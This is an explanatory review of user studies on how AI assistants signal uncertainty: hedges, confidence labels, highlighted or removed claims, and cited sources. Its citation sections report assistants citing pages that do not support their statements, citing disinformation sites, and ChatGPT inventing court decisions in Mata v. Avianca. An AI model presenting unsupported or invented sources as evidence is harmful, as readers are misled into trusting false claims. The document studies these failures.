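All four differences between first-person hedges and no hedges were statistically significant, but none of the differences between impersonal hedges and no hedges were. Neither kind of hedge significantly changed how trustworthy people thought the system was. The wording may have affected what people thought caused the uncertainty. Those who saw first-person hedges more often attributed it to the AI's own limits (20.7%, compared with 7.4%), while those who saw impersonal hedges more often attributed it to conflicting information or a difficult question.

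Hedging lowered reliance on right answers as well as wrong ones. The next table shows how often people answered correctly in the two groups that saw hedges:

| | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

A first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 when the AI was wrong. An impersonal hedge lowered it by 11.7 points and raised it by 15.2. Across all the questions the AI answered correctly, however, people who saw hedges did no worse than people who saw none, who got 88.5% of those questions right. This may be partly because seeing hedges on some answers made people rely more on right answers without one. Kim and colleagues present this breakdown as exploratory, so it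 is less certain than the main results.

The researchers also placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges could therefore help people only by making them more careful. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the internet for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. On questions the AI got wrong, they still did worse than people without the AI, who got 64.7% of those questions right.

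### Labels, percentages, bubbles and sources

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, October 2026) compared worded confidence with other ways of presenting it. Its three studies used data from spring and early summer 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot.

They began by interviewing eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI weekly or daily. All wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, and most preferred a percentage to "high" or "low" because it seemed more exact. But they disagreed about what the percentage measured. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings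 during the interview.

These differences affect what a reader should do. Suppose an answer with 20 claims is labeled "85% confident". On the first reading, there is a 15% chance that the answer is wrong. On the second, three of the claims are wrong and the reader should look for them. On the third, the number doesn't show whether the claims are true, because the source could be wrong. Someone who thinks the system has already checked the answer may not look for errors.

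The survey covered 1,000 US adults who used chatbots at least once a month. For health advice, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident, compared with 59% for everyday information such as recipes. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources provided.

About 96% said they checked answers at least some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. Both figures may be too high. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the links' titles as reading the sources.

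In the experiment, 5,151 US adults each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. In the wrong answers, the chatbot advised watering the plant every day, multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, or gave a starting dose five times too high.

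Some participants saw only the answer. The others saw one of five indicators with it:

- a label reading high or low confidence
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- the high or low rating in a more prominent chat bubble
- icons for sources
- source icons with worded confidence, such as "Plant experts agree" or advice to double-check

Warren and colleagues asked participants to rate the answer and the chatbot from 1 to 5, then revealed whether the answer was right and asked again. The effect sizes below are differences measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. The researchers reported all of them except the second, which is calculated from their averages.

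| Comparison | Effect size |
|---|---|
| **Before the reveal** | |
| Perceived accuracy: right or wrong answer | 0.16 |
| Perceived accuracy: high or low confidence | about 0.17 |
| Trust: confidence label or percentage | 0.13 |
| Trust: source icons or percentage | 0.16 |
| Trust: gardening or medicine | 0.25 |
| **After the reveal** | |
| Trust: right or wrong answer | 1.94 |
| Overall impression: right or wrong answer | 2.40 |

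Participants rated answers as slightly more accurate when they were shown with high rather than low confidence (3.77 versus 3.62). Whether an answer was actually right had a similarly small effect on the ratings. The researchers had attached high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so the indicator influenced participants even though it gave no information about which answers were right.

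The choice of indicator accounted for only about 0.3% of the variation in trust, and no indicator led to significantly more trust than showing none. Source icons with worded confidence were rated highest for giving people enough information to judge the answer, but the only significant difference was with the chat bubble (effect size 0.14).

Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on their trust or overall impression. Correctness accounted for almost half of the variation in trust. The indicator's lack of effect is partly to be expected, since a confidence label adds nothing when the reader already knows the answer is wrong. The label could still have changed how people felt about the chatbot, for example if they gave it credit for a warning, but the comparison showed no lasting difference.

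Trust fell more on average after high-confidence answers (by 0.57 points) than after low-confidence ones (by 0.41). Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge a confident error harshly because it breaks an expectation the indicator created. But high confidence had also made people more favourable at the start, so part of the larger fall may be the loss of that advantage.

They also suggest that confidence indicators had less effect on medical answers. People did trust those answers less, but the effect of high or low confidence on perceived accuracy and on later changes in trust did not differ significantly between topics.

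Confidence markers may still be useful despite the small effects. Participants saw a single answer and had nothing to decide, so they had no chance to learn whether the indicator was reliable and little reason to care. Someone who uses the same assistant every day could find out that its "low confidence" answers are often wrong and start checking them.

### Objections to hedging

One objection is that people understand the same words differently. If "likely" means 70% to one reader and 90% to another, and both need 80% certainty, only the second will use the claim. Developers can at least choose words by how people usually understand them. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) provides a large collection of hedges with human ratings of the confidence each expresses. Developers can use these ratings to replace a word that most people misread,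 but two readers may still understand the new word differently.

A percentage avoids that problem, but the interviews show that people may disagree about what it is a percentage of. Warren and colleagues recommend explaining what the number means and how the system calculated it. Developers could also publish how often claims marked 85% turn out to be right. The disagreement matters less when readers use the percentages only to decide what to check first, because the percentages then only need to rank the claims sensibly, as Cara's underconfident figures did.

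Constant hedging raises another problem, since it is as uninformative as constant assurance. Yona and colleagues accept this, and for that reason want each hedge to depend on the model's confidence in that particular answer. Kim and colleagues' random hedges may seem to show that even uninformative ones help, but they helped because half the AI's answers were wrong. Suppose people reacted in the same way to an assistant that was right 80% of the time. The average effect of an impersonal hedge placed at random would be

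$$0.8 \times (-11.7) + 0.2 \times 15.2 \approx -6.3 \text{ points}$$

A first-person hedge would also do slightly more harm than good, with an average effect of −0.7 points. But if the same assistant put impersonal hedges on 60% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones, people's overall accuracy would rise by about 0.9 points. The gain could be larger if people learned that the hedges were informative and reacted more strongly to them. An assistant has to hedge more selectively as it becomes more accurate.

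Another objection is commercial, since an honest assistant may look worse than a more confident-sounding rival. Kim and colleagues found that people were less willing to use a system that hedged in the first person, even though the hedges helped them answer more questions correctly. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, before people learned the truth, they thought high-confidence answers were more accurate. Both results fit Zhou and co-authors' finding that the human ratings used in training tend to penalize expressions of uncertainty.

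Yona and colleagues reply that hedges needn't get in the way, because an assistant can flag one date or one line of code and leave the rest alone. This is plausible, but they don't test it on users. People preferred the answers from *MetaFaith* in 83% of comparisons, but the other answers came from a simpler prompt that also asked for uncertainty. The result suggests that people prefer better hedging to worse hedging, but it doesn't show that they would choose a hedged answer over a confident one.

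Better evidence for honesty comes from experiments in which people discovered errors. Once Warren and colleagues revealed which answers were correct, trust depended far more on correctness than on any indicator. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game, confident errors damaged trust more than correct answers given with low confidence. But participants in both experiments learned every time the system was wrong. If nobody looks up a wrong date that an assistant stated confidently, the error doesn't reduce trust, so a more confident competitor may keep its advantage where users seldom check. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, impersonal hedges did not make people less willing to use the system, but they did not significantly improve people's overall accuracy either.

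## Highlighting, removing or blurring doubtful claims

A hedge leaves a doubtful claim in the answer with a warning to the reader. A system that scores each claim separately can also colour the doubtful claims, colour the sound ones, delete the doubtful ones, or rewrite them so vaguely that they are no longer wrong. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared all four options with an ordinary answer.

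### Four ways to treat a doubtful claim

The 148 participants worked at IBM, as the researchers did. Each imagined being a journalist and read four short biographies, for a total of 592 readings. ChatGPT had written the biographies for Min and colleagues' FActScore, and human annotators had already labelled each atomic fact as right or wrong. A biography contained 34 facts on average, of which 43% were wrong. Hardly any participants had heard of the people described.

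Each participant saw only one of five designs. Do and Geyer illustrate them with a sentence about a man who studied architecture:

| Design | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950 |
| Doubtful text highlighted | The same sentence, with the doubtful part in orange |
| Sound text highlighted | The same sentence, with the sound part in blue |
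| Doubtful text removed | He studied architecture [..] |
| Doubtful text made vague | He studied architecture before moving to another country in the 1950s |

After each biography, participants judged whether a statement taken from ChatGPT's original answer was correct. They could open the person's Wikipedia page to check. At the end, they rated their trust in the system.

| | Ordinary | Doubtful highlighted | Sound highlighted | Removed | Made vague |
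|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (1–5) | 3.22 | 3.23 | 3.31 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| Perceived correctness (1–5) | 3.15 | 2.78 | 3.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| Perceived completeness (1–5) | 3.45 | 3.39 | 3.61 | 3.07 | 3.43 |
| Statements judged correctly | 78% | 66% | 78% | 86% | 90% |
| Opened the Wikipedia page | 58% | 37% | 60% | 59% | 56% |

People trusted the system more when it removed or blurred doubtful claims than when it used any of the other three designs, and they thought its answers were more accurate. The evidence that they also judged statements better is weaker. Removing and blurring both did significantly better than highlighting on this measure, but their lead over the ordinary answer could be due to chance. Do and Geyer's conclusion that hiding doubtful text calibrates trust better than an ordinary answer therefore goes further than their results support.

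The poor result for highlighting doubtful text is surprising, because the highlights followed the annotators' labels. Someone who rejected every statement marked in orange and accepted the rest would have judged almost all of them correctly. Removing the text gave people the same information in another form, since a statement missing from the biography was false, and they seem to have found this easier to use. Perhaps this is because people can still read and remember a false claim marked in orange. Some people may also have skipped Wikipedia because they thought the system had already checked the claims, although the difference in how often people opened the page could be due to chance.

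Do and Geyer cite an earlier experiment in which an AI system highlighted parts of its output that users would probably need to edit. Some participants wondered why the system was pointing out its own mistakes and felt it should leave them out. That complaint is fair if the system can tell that a claim is false, but usually it can only estimate how likely that is, and some of the claims it flags are true.

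### Was the extra trust warranted?

People in the experiment had good reason to trust the filtered text more. In the unfiltered biographies, 57% of the claims were correct. Removing the doubtful claims or making them vague left no claims that the annotators had labelled false.

However, the system that participants rated was reliable because annotators had decided which claims were false and the researchers had corrected the vague sentences by hand. Automatic estimators are much less accurate. For example, about half of the claims that SpanUQ removed were true.

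Suppose an automatic filter catches 80% of the false claims in a biography but also deletes 20% of the true ones. If the biography has 34 claims and 15 are false, about 3 false claims and 15 true ones remain, so one in six of the remaining claims is false. The text would look much like the filtered biographies in the experiment, with the same "[..]" where claims had been. Do and Geyer didn't test whether people would notice the difference and trust the text less.

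Participants who trusted the system more didn't report a better sense of when it might be wrong. They rated this sense at 3.12 when the system removed doubtful text and 2.97 when it made the text vague, compared with 3.26 for the ordinary answer and 3.69 for orange highlights. None of these differences was statistically significant. If the filter got worse, these readers would have little warning.

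Removing claims can also leave out something the reader needs. Participants rated the shortened biographies only slightly less complete than the ordinary ones, but they knew almost nothing about the people, so they couldn't tell what was missing. A patient reading about a medicine might not notice a missing side effect either. Do and Geyer warn against applying their findings to high-stakes decisions that need human checking. For general use, they suggest keeping the text short but letting readers see the hidden parts by moving the mouse over the answer.

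Blurring a doubtful claim preserves more of the sentence than removing it, but the new version can still be false. "Another country in the 1950s" is wrong if the man moved in 1962 or never left home. If the wording is too vague, the sentence is true but useless to a journalist who needs the date.

Readers also can't tell from a vague sentence that the system changed anything. Someone reading a biography may assume the exact date wasn't important enough to include.

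### Colouring every phrase

Do and Geyer's highlights had only two levels, but a system can also colour the whole answer on a scale from doubtful to sound. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. A 2024 paper by an overlapping team, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, had introduced the idea and found that people preferred it.

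In the first experiment, participants saw an answer about Beyoncé's films beside a source text. The researchers had written the answer and made about half of it wrong. The second experiment used a medical question and one about human resources. A program scored each phrase by comparing it with a correct version of the answer, which an ordinary assistant wouldn't have.

Each participant rated the plain answer first and then several marked versions of it. The table shows average ratings from 1 to 7 for the versions that marked whole phrases:

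| Design | Trust, first experiment | Trust, second experiment | Ease of checking, first | Ease of checking, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 2.63 | 2.75 | 4.29 | 4.81 |
| Every phrase coloured | 3.31 | 3.67 | 4.74 | 5.03 |
| Only low-scoring phrases coloured | 3.22 | 3.38 | 4.53 | 4.58 |
| Every phrase with a number | 3.21 | 3.55 | 4.38 | 4.51 |

People preferred the version with every phrase coloured. When they ranked all seven versions in the second experiment, its average position was 2.56, compared with 5.14 for the plain answer. They also rated it easier to check than the plain answer in the first experiment, but in the second experiment the difference was small enough to be chance (p = 0.27). When every word had its own colour or number, people in the second experiment found the answer harder to check than plain text.

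Do and colleagues measured opinions, so their results don't show whether the colours helped anyone find an error. Participants also all saw the plain version first and then learned what the colours were for, which may have raised the ratings of the marked versions. In Do and Geyer's experiment, where each person saw only one design, orange highlights didn't increase trust.

The researchers suggest that the colours may help people calibrate their trust. Those who had first thought the answer accurate trusted it less after seeing the colours, while the others trusted it more. But only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second had thought the answer accurate. Unusually high or low first ratings also tend to move towards the middle when people rate something again, so some of this change would probably have happened without the colours.

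Colouring everything has another possible advantage, which these experiments didn't test. It leaves no unmarked text whose meaning the reader has to guess.

### What unmarked text implies

If a system marks some claims as doubtful, readers may assume it has checked and approved the rest. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *The Implied Truth Effect*, which looked at warnings on false news headlines. Fact-checkers can examine only a small share of what people publish, so a headline without a warning may be one they approved or one they never saw.

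A reader who follows Bayes' rule should believe a headline somewhat more if it has no warning. Let $\pi$ be the reader's initial belief that the headline is true, $c$ the chance that someone checked it and $e$ the chance that a checker gets it wrong. A true headline receives a warning only if someone checks it and makes a mistake. A false one receives a warning if someone checks it and gets it right. With the same chance of checking and error for true and false headlines, the reader's belief after seeing no warning is

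$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{no warning}) = \frac{\pi(1-ce)}{\pi(1-ce) + (1-\pi)\bigl(1-c(1-e)\bigr)}$$

This is higher than $\pi$ whenever checkers look at some headlines and are right more often than wrong. Suppose a reader gives a headline a 50% chance of being true and thinks that checkers examine half of all headlines without making mistakes. The absence of a warning raises the chance to

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 67\%$$

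If the checkers actually examine only one headline in ten, the right figure is about 53%. The reader was right to believe the headline more, but overestimated how many headlines the checkers examine and so raised the figure 14 points too far.

A possible remedy in the model is for checkers to label true headlines as well as false ones. A headline without a label is then one that nobody has checked. True and false headlines are equally likely to have no label, so the reader's belief that an unlabeled headline is true stays at 50%.

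Pennycook and colleagues tested the first prediction with 5,271 Americans in July and August 2017. Each rated 24 headlines, half of them false. For one group, six of the twelve false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had recently begun using. Compared with a group that saw no warnings, this group rated the six marked headlines as somewhat less accurate and the unmarked headlines, including the six false ones, as somewhat more accurate.

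In a second study, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing, and the warning was a more noticeable "FALSE" label. Again, people were more willing to share unmarked headlines when others carried a warning. When some true headlines also had a "TRUE" label, this effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. Many of those who saw only warnings thought the unmarked headlines had passed a check, and far fewer thought so when they saw both labels.

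These results concern separate headlines, and the experiments on AI answers described here don't establish whether the same thing happens within a single answer. Do and Geyer's orange highlights covered every false claim, so no false claim was left unmarked for people to believe. Researchers could test for the effect by leaving some invented claims unmarked and comparing belief in them with belief among readers who see no marks.

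The effect might be stronger in an AI answer than in a news feed. People know that fact-checkers can't examine every headline, but they may assume that a program has checked every sentence in an answer. On the other hand, all the claims in an answer come from the same model, so if one is marked as doubtful, readers may reasonably question how reliable the model is on that topic and doubt the rest too. They have less reason to do this with headlines from different publishers.

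Readers are justified in trusting unflagged claims somewhat more if the flags are reasonably accurate. In the earlier example of the 20-claim answer, the better flags raised an unflagged claim's chance of being correct from 80% to 93%. Readers go wrong if they treat 93% as 100%, or if they trust the weaker flags as much as the better ones. To avoid this, they need to know what share of errors the flags usually catch.

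### Directing a limited number of checks

Marks may be most useful to people who already intend to check an answer but don't have time to check all of it. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system for such readers in *U-Lens*. It marks doubtful words, sentences and longer passages, and possible conflicts between statements, and lists them in order of priority. Selecting one opens a card that explains what may be wrong and suggests how to check it.

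A small statistical model sets the order for most of these marks, using the probabilities Qwen3-8B gave to its words when it wrote the answer. GPT-5.4 labeled 7,059 pieces of text, using web search, to train and test this scorer. The scorer's AUC was 0.726, so it ranked text better than chance but made many mistakes.

Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 each checked two long answers before passing them to an imaginary teammate. They used U-Lens for one answer. For the other, they saw only a label on each sentence showing low, medium or high support. They could make at most five checks per answer, for example by opening a Wikipedia page or asking another model.

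| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Inspection precision | 50% | 92% |
| Checks spent on text without errors, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Checks that ended in a correct judgement | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

Inspection precision is presumably the share of inspected passages that contained a real error. All the differences were statistically significant except the ten-point improvement in correct judgements, which a study with more participants might also have confirmed. With U-Lens, nearly all the passages people checked contained real errors, but more than a quarter of their judgements were still wrong. Finding the right passage saves time, but the reader still has to find good evidence and interpret it correctly.

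It is less clear which part of U-Lens helped. The scorer was less accurate for whole sentences (an AUC of 0.650) than for individual words (0.717), so people who saw only sentence labels got less accurate information as well as less explanation. The study also had no group that saw plain text.

The 92% precision may not hold for everyday answers either. Only 19% of the text in the scorer's test was unsupported, and a scorer with an AUC of 0.73 wouldn't normally reach such high precision at that rate. The researchers chose the study's 12 answers from 150 candidates, partly by how many errors they contained, which may have made the task easier for U-Lens.

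Thirteen participants said that U-Lens drew their attention to details they would normally have assumed to be right, and one mentioned birthplaces as an example. But six worried that it broke up their reading or made them overlook other text. One hadn't read the unmarked parts very carefully, and another said of an unmarked sentence containing an error, "there is no way I would verify that sentence".

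This narrower attention is related to the implied truth effect but differs from it, because people can skip a sentence without believing it more. Mei and colleagues didn't measure how many errors people missed in unmarked text, so it's unclear how much harm this does. At least one participant did the opposite and, when not in a hurry, would spend extra time looking for problems that U-Lens had missed.

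### Highlights that make wrong answers convincing

A highlight can mislead readers who take it to mean more than it does. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) introduced Highlighted Chain of Thought, in which the model first repeats the question and tags its key facts, then writes out its reasoning and tags each place where it uses one of them. Readers see matching colours in the question and the answer. The method improved the accuracy of several models, all now old, by about two to three percentage points on most kinds of task.

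The colours show where a fact came from but not whether the reasoning is right. A model can copy every number correctly from a question and then multiply where it should have divided.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how people respond to these highlights by asking 63 students to judge answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Half the answers were wrong, and students had at most two minutes for each. One group saw the answers with highlights, and the other saw the same answers without them.

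| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 45.2% | 27.8% |
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |

With highlights, students decided faster and accepted more answers, both right and wrong. Acceptance rose by 5.7 points for right answers and 17.4 points for wrong ones. This narrowed the gap between the two from 51 points to 39, so students were worse at telling them apart. Judging by how much individual students varied, and assuming that the groups were about the same size, the increase for right answers could easily be chance, while the increase for wrong ones probably isn't.

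Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right more often than in this experiment, so highlights could still make people's judgements more accurate overall. If $p$ is the share of right answers, the change in people's accuracy is

$$5.7p - 17.4(1-p)$$

This is above zero when $p$ is more than about 75%. If the model is right 90% of the time, people's accuracy would rise by about 3.4 points.

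But this calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious. The earlier reader gains 1 point from using something correct and loses 9 from using something false. Out of 100 answers, 90 of them right, highlights would lead this reader to accept about 5.1 more right answers, gaining about 5 points, and 1.7 more wrong ones, losing nearly 16. The same highlights could therefore help someone doing practice problems and harm someone calculating a dose.

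Do and Geyer's blue highlights, which marked sound text, didn't have this effect, and people judged statements equally well with or without them. Those highlights were based on labels of whether each claim was true. The ones in Highlighted Chain of Thought looked similar but didn't indicate whether claims were true, and students may have taken them as a sign that the answer had been checked.

### Marks in products

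In September 2023, Google went beyond a general warning and added a double-check button to its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini. When a user clicked it, the system compared statements in the answer with Google Search results and coloured some of the statements. Google may have changed the design since, but the original version illustrates several of the problems above.

Green meant that Search had found similar content. Orange meant that it had found either different content or nothing relevant. Text stayed unmarked if there wasn't enough information to assess it or if it didn't state a fact.

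Because the button marked supported statements as well as doubtful ones, readers had less reason to assume that unmarked text had been checked. A similar remedy worked for headlines. The orange marks were harder to interpret because they covered both claims that other pages contradict and claims that other pages don't mention, and the contradicted ones are probably false more often. A true but obscure detail could get the same colour as an invented one.

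The button also helped only those who clicked it. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, more than half of the people who could choose whether to use a similar tool didn't use it. Green marks could mislead readers because the similar content could itself be wrong, like the satire about bees.

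## Citing sources

Google's double-check button looked for sources after the chatbot had answered. Many assistants now include sources in the answer itself, usually as small numbers that link to web pages. A citation lets readers open the evidence and judge it, which a hedge or a coloured phrase does not. If they don't open it, what they can infer from the citation depends on how it was added.

### How a citation gets into an answer

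An assistant with search usually finds its sources before it writes. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepTRACE* that the system gives the model the question and the text of the retrieved pages, and tells it to write an answer with citations. The pages exist, because the system has just fetched them, but the model may still add a detail from its training and cite one of those pages for it.

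A system can also write the answer first and attach sources later. For an experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) sent ChatGPT's finished answer to Google and used the top results as its citations. These pages exist, but they didn't influence the answer. A search engine will usually find pages on the same topic whether the answer is right or wrong.

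Without search, a model can only write a reference from what it learned in training, much as it writes a person's birthday. It may invent the source as well as the content, as ChatGPT did with the court decisions cited in *Mata v. Avianca*.

| How the system makes the citation | Is the source sure to exist? | Is it sure to support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieves the source before writing | Yes, if a program copies the address from the search results | No |
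| Attaches the source afterwards | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| Generates the reference from memory | No | No |

To establish that a source supports a claim, a person or program has to compare the claim with the source's text. A system can do this before it shows a citation, however it found the source. Programs that judge support make mistakes, so this check makes support more likely but does not guarantee it.

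### Precision and recall

Researchers measure citation support in two ways. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences whose citations fully support them. Suppose an assistant writes four sentences about Illingworth and Jack's study. Source A is the paper, and source B is an imaginary news item about the workshops.

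| Sentence | Sources cited | Sources that support it |
|---|---|---|
| The workshops took place in Manchester and Bristol. | A, B | A, B |
| The participants in Bristol were asylum seekers and refugees. | A | A, B |
| The study was qualitative. | None | A |
| Poetry boosted memory by 27%. | A | None |

Three of the four citations support their sentences, so precision is 75%. Only the first two sentences have citations that support them, so recall is 50%. Precision is how often a reader who opens a link will find what the sentence claims, and recall is how much of the answer they could confirm this way. A system could reach 100% precision by citing only the easiest sentence, but its recall would then be 25%.

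Narayanan Venkit and colleagues use slightly different measures. Their "citation accuracy" is the same as precision. "Citation thoroughness" is the share of all possible correct citations that the system gave, which is three out of five here, or 60%. They also measure the share of statements that none of the listed sources supports, whether or not the statement has a citation. Here that is only the sentence about memory, or 25%.

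A claim can do well on all these measures and still be false, as the satire about bees showed.

### How well citations hold up

In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public systems. Of these, 168 came from a website about contested issues, and experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology had contributed the rest. Some of the systems were ordinary search assistants. Others were "deep research" modes, which search in several stages and write a long report. The table gives results for the deep research modes and for GPT-5's ordinary search:

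| System | Citations that support their statement | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | Listed sources never cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| YouChat, deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% | 66.3% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 32.6% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% | 57.5% |
| Gemini, deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% | 14.5% |
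| GPT-5, ordinary search | 31.4% | 58.9% | 51.7% |

The paper's abstract gives an accuracy range of 40–80% for the deep research modes. The lower end seems to come from Gemini, whose accuracy is listed as 50.3% in the results table but 40.3% in the discussion. GPT-5's ordinary search falls below that range, and the three other search assistants had accuracies between 40% and 68%.

Perplexity's figures are hard to reconcile. Its average report had about six citations, of which three or four were accurate. It also had about seven relevant statements, but so few were supported that there would be only one supported statement in every six reports. For both sets of figures to be right, nearly all the accurate citations would have to belong to statements judged irrelevant, which are typically introductions and conclusions without factual content.

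Small differences between systems mean little, because GPT-5 judged whether each source supported each statement, and its judgments correlated only moderately with people's (0.62, where 1 is perfect) in the 100 cases that both judged.

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) got much better results in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*. They asked each assistant about 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on topics such as health, climate change and the war in Ukraine. They asked about each claim in six ways, some worded as if by a fact-checker and others as if by someone who believed the claim. A language model then compared each factual statement in the answers with the cited pages.

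| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements that a cited source supports | 82.8% | 84.5% | 86.0% | 74.1% |
| Statements that a credible source supports | 77.3% | 75.5% | 81.1% | 71.6% |
| Conversations citing a disinformation site | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 4% |

GPT-5 supported about twice as large a share of its statements here as it did with ordinary search in *DeepTRACE*. The questions probably explain part of the difference, since fact-checkers had already published articles on these claims that the assistants could find. The two studies also used different models as judges. A company could quote either result as its "citation accuracy", so the figure means little without the questions and the method.

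The last two rows of the table show why a source's support for a claim isn't enough. On the war in Ukraine, the assistants cited disinformation sources about 130 times, and roughly three quarters of these sources had ties to Russian propaganda outlets. Qwen Chat rarely cited such sites, but when it did, about 60% of the factual statements in the answer rested on them, and a reader who opened the links would have found those statements there.

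Both studies tested systems from 2025. HalluHard, from 2026, suggests that newer models still have this problem. Those with search often misstated the papers they cited, although the questions were chosen to be hard.

### Trust in relevant and random citations

In March 2024, Ding and colleagues had 303 people each ask a website ten questions of their own. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, answered in at most three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, answers came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were the top search results for the answer. For others, they were links taken at random from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the distance to the Moon might cite a page about tax.

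Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Both groups with citations trusted the answers significantly more than the group without, but the difference between one citation and five could be due to chance.

After adjusting for differences such as age and education, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. Judging by the standard errors, the smaller increase could easily be chance, so the evidence that trust rose even with random citations is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests.

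Most participants had no way to tell relevant citations from random ones, because a citation appeared only as a number in square brackets until someone moved the mouse over it to see its web address. Participants did this for 9.8% of the answers that had citations. For these checks alone to produce the 0.27-point gap between relevant and random citations, each checked answer would have had to lose nearly 3 points. But checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all cited answers.

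Much of the gap therefore probably came from differences between the groups of participants. The statistical tests also seem to treat each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes all the results look more certain than they are. The experiment gives some evidence that a citation raises trust, but no good evidence that people who never look at citations respond to their quality. Even that first effect may depend on the setting, because Warren and colleagues ran a much larger experiment and found no significant increase in trust from source icons.

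Participants trusted answers less when they had checked a citation. Checking could have lowered their trust, since a web address about tax under an answer about the Moon is a reason for doubt. But people may also check because they already doubt an answer. Ding and colleagues expected this, based on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them.

The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because participants chose which answers to check and rated each answer only once. Trust in later answers did not fall after a check, even when the citation was random, which suggests that doubt often came first. Researchers could test this by having randomly chosen participants check answers and comparing their ratings with everyone else's. They would also need a stricter check, since a web address can show that a page is about the wrong subject but not whether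 it supports a particular claim.

### Explanations, sources and inconsistencies

Ding and colleagues measured trust but not whether the answers were right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, looked at how sources affect reliance on right and wrong answers separately. (Sunnie Kim also led the experiment on first-person and impersonal hedges.)

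They began by watching 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. In 13 of 48 tasks, ChatGPT's first answer was wrong, and in nine of those the participant ended up agreeing with it. Checking sources helped some people. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and a participant who had accepted its answer noticed the mistake after checking the sources. But participants still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer in four of the 30 tasks in which they checked sources.

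In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. One question was whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to do their own searches.

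| | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an explanation | Rose | Rose |
| Adding sources | Rose, but less than with an explanation | Fell |

Right and wrong answers were equally likely to have sources, so participants couldn't tell which answers to accept from the presence of links alone. Those who relied less on wrong answers must have learned something from the addresses or the linked pages. An explanation also contained information, but it came from the same model as the answer and gave reasons to accept it.

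Of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers, three contained contradictory statements. People relied less on the answers with these explanations than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or none. But the contradictions arose naturally and affected only three questions, so something else about those questions could have made people doubt the answers.

Participants were unlikely to know the answers, and the links were their only approved way to check. People may have less reason to open links in everyday use. Sources, explanations or both also made participants more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, so a link could settle readers' doubts even if they don't open it.

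### Mentioning evidence and showing it

An assistant can also refer to evidence without linking to it, for example by attributing a deadline to an agency's official notice. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked for references with and without links in two collections of real conversations with assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. They studied 368,644 exchanges in which the assistant made a checkable claim and the user replied to it.

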